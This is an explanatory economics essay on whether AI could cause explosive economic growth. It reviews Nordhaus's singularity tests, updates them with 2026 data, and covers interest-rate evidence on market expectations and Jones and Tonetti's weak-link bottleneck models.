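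Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived seven such predictions and checked them against American data. By a singularity he means economic growth of more than 20% a year. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, but this need not speed up the whole economy, because computation can't replace goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

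### Two routes to faster growth

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers switch towards something when it becomes cheaper. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else and people buy about 12.5% more of it, the elasticity is 1.25, and they spend a larger share of their money on computing. If they buy only 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the share shrinks.

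Faster growth could come from what consumers buy. Suppose they buy only information, where productivity grows by 10% a year, and handicrafts, where it doesn't grow at all. If ε is the elasticity, then

growth of the ratio of information spending to handicraft spending = (ε − 1) × (10% − 0%).

With ε at 1.25, the ratio grows by 2.5% a year. Computers' share of spending was about 2.0% in 2000, so it would have reached 2.6% by 2010, close to the actual figure. This increase raises consumption growth by only 0.06 percentage points, and computers would need about 150 years to reach half of all spending. Growth could never exceed the information sector's 10%, so a revised version, Nordhaus (2017), concludes that consumer demand alone cannot produce a singularity. If ε is below 1, handicrafts eventually take nearly all spending, and growth falls towards zero. Economists call this drag on growth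 Baumol's cost disease.

Production is the more powerful route, because machines can help to make more machines. In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = a × (h + s × Y/K) + (1 − a) × n.

Here a is capital's share of income, h is the yearly improvement in information capital (such as computers and software), s is the fraction of output invested, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and n is the growth rate of the labour force. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, a rises towards 1. Output per unit of capital then grows at rate h, so s × Y/K keeps rising and growth increases without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero and output per person stops growing.

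Nordhaus simulated the first case with a constant labour force, h at 10% and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income was shrinking. Output in this model grows as a double exponential, like Ord's counterexample to the hyperbola, so it remains finite at every date despite the word "singularity".

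Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in the simulation accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. Information capital improves by 10% a year throughout, and growth rises only because that capital makes up a growing share of the economy. Accelerating output growth would therefore not prove that technology was advancing faster.

### The seven tests

The first test in the table concerns consumers and the other six concern production. Where a row gives three figures, they are for 1960–1990, 1990–2000 and the years from 2000 to 2012 or 2013.

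| Prediction | American data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | In up to 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share tended to fall | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and drifted down slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
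| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.4%, 1.5% and 0.5% a year | Negative |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.1% a year | Negative |

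In the 1990s, capital was shrinking relative to output more than twice as fast as in earlier decades, whereas the theory required it to grow. Someone who followed only wages and productivity might have suspected that a singularity was starting, because wages grew faster than before and productivity was accelerating by the end of the decade.

Neither positive result suggested that a singularity was close. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%. Nordhaus extended the recent trend in a straight line and estimated that the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He called this projection primitive. If his theory is right, the date is probably too late, because capital's share should rise faster as growth picks up. In the other positive result, information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

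Even if the statistics miss much of what computers do for people, the two positive tests are largely unaffected, because they compare sums of money and don't depend on price indexes. For the productivity test, Nordhaus calculated that consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. He wrote that if official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate total growth by 0.025 points. The correct result is 0.25 points, a fifth of average TFP growth and too large to ignore. But 10 points was his upper limit, and even a constant error of that size would not hide an acceleration.

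In the 2017 version, Nordhaus replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with two others. The first looked for unexplained productivity gains outside the information industries, where unmeasured improvements in computers ought to show up, and found no broad acceleration. The second estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, on which the whole theory depends. His estimate was close to 1, and he could not tell from the data whether the true value was above or below that. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that surveys of published estimates typically find a median of around 0.5, which would rule out this kind of singularity. Nordhaus (2021), the journal version, still concluded that the singularity is not near. He presented the tests as a possible early warning, according to the extract in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024).

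### The same indicators in 2026

Labour's share fell to a record low of 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves 47% for capital, whose share Nordhaus defines broadly as everything not paid to workers. If capital's share keeps rising at his rate of 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2096. The test is still positive, but the record low has hardly changed the projected date.

Productivity and wages still fail their tests. Productivity growth is back at its post-war average, not above it. Hourly pay rose only 1.0% more than consumer prices in the year to the third quarter, according to The Tribune (2026). That is no faster than the 1.1% a year Nordhaus found for 2000–2013, although he adjusted for a different set of prices.

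The share of income paid for computers is also evidence against a singularity. Jones and Tonetti find that payments for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% of business income to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but have since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than in 2000, but its price has fallen so far that they pay a smaller share of income for it, as an elasticity below 1 implies. However, the data come from a December 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on data centres.

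That spending could soon make several of Nordhaus's tests look more positive at once. An investment boom raises information capital's share of all capital and the ratio of capital to output. It also gives each worker more equipment, which raises output per hour, and if chip makers earn high profits, capital's share of income rises too. All of this could happen even if the new computers replaced very few workers. If three tests each have a 20% chance of a false alarm and are independent, all three give false alarms together less than 1% of the time. That rises to 20% if a single investment boom causes all the false alarms.

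Some of the tests are also linked by arithmetic. When wages and productivity are measured with the same prices, wage growth equals productivity growth plus the percentage change in labour's share of income. If that share is about 60% and falls by 0.47 percentage points a year, wages grow about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. A positive result for capital's share therefore makes a negative result for wages more likely, at least until productivity growth rises sharply. Because the tests are linked, Nordhaus's five negative results amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

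### What real interest rates reveal about expectations

All of these series describe what has already happened, while interest rates also depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that AI should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether investors expect it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in the future, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that this should affect even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds.

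In the standard theory of saving,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% a year and γ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%.

The effect is much smaller when investors consider such growth possible but unlikely. In one example, savers who are certain that growth will stay at 2% would pay 41 cents for a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years, a return of 3% a year. If they were certain that growth would jump to 20% after ten years, they would pay about one cent, because another dollar would matter little to people that rich. If they were certain of extinction before the bond paid out, they would pay nothing. Savers who see a 10% chance of either the jump or extinction would pay about 37 cents,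 which raises the return only to a little over 3.3%. A 50% chance would raise it to a little over 5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think an explosion or a catastrophe is likely, but poor evidence that they put the chance below 10%.

In a blog post before their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The paper adds survey evidence from many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

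Real rates have risen since then, but mostly for other reasons. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds rose from about −0.5% at the end of 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. Around two-thirds of that increase came in 2022, largely before the release of ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Heavy government borrowing and borrowing to build data centres can also raise yields, even if no lender expects explosive growth. A yield of 2.5% is ordinary for an economy that grows by 2% a year.

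Markets may also fail to reflect the views of the few investors who expect an explosion. Someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before being proved right. Someone who expects extinction can benefit only by borrowing and spending now, because they wouldn't be alive to collect any winnings. But many people who fear a catastrophe would probably keep saving in case they survive it.

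Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The standard formula assumes that growth gives people more of the same goods, so each extra dollar matters less to them. But if people expect AI to produce something no one can buy today, such as a treatment that slows ageing, they may save more to afford it.

Even the direction of the effect is disputed. In the 2015 paper, Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. His equations seem to imply the opposite, because in the accelerating case output per unit of capital rises without limit, and so does the return on capital.

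### Fast progress in one task, slow growth in the total

Both kinds of test look for the economic effects of technology, but technology can advance very fast in some tasks with little effect on total output. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links". If production needs every task and firms can't easily substitute one for another, the slowest tasks limit total output.

Take an economy with two tasks, computing and care, in which computing at first earns 10% of income. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

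Y = 1 / (0.1/A + 0.9/B),

where A is the amount of computing and B the amount of care, both starting at 1. Computing doubles every two years and care grows by 1% a year.

| Year | Computing | Care | Total output | Yearly growth over the past decade | Computing's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 10% |
| 10 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
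| 30 | 32,768 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.0% | under 0.001% |

Output growth halves after the first decade, even though computing keeps improving at the same rate. If computing doubled every year from year 10 instead of every two years, there would be 32 times as much computing by year 20 as in the table, but total output would be only about 0.01% higher. Even a perfectly measured output series would show almost no sign of this acceleration. By contrast, if growth in care rose from 1% to 2% in year 10, total growth would immediately rise by nearly one percentage point.

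Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the most extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of income, and nothing else changes:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)).

Software earns about 2% of income, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might earn a third of income. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, automating all of it would raise GDP by 19%. At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure precisely. The formula also leaves out the further rise in output if the people who used to do the automated work moved to the remaining tasks.

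In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that still require people.

To see how long that might take, Jones and Tonetti simulated an economy that gradually automates both production and research. In one version, they assumed that machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, their estimate of the average for American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. They ran this version with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually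 explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% in the second, but for the next 75 years income per person is practically the same in all three.

These simulations also show how much Nordhaus's tests depend on his theory. In the third case, growth accelerates for more than a century while capital's share of income stays near 37%, so a test based on a rising share would miss the acceleration.

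The estimate of 3.6 points is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each period. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate falls to 0.1 points. In a second version, they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always perform some essential tasks.

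Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come sooner. It cites Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30%. In their computer-industry version, income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year in 2020, but output per hour in the American economy as a whole has grown about half as fast since then.
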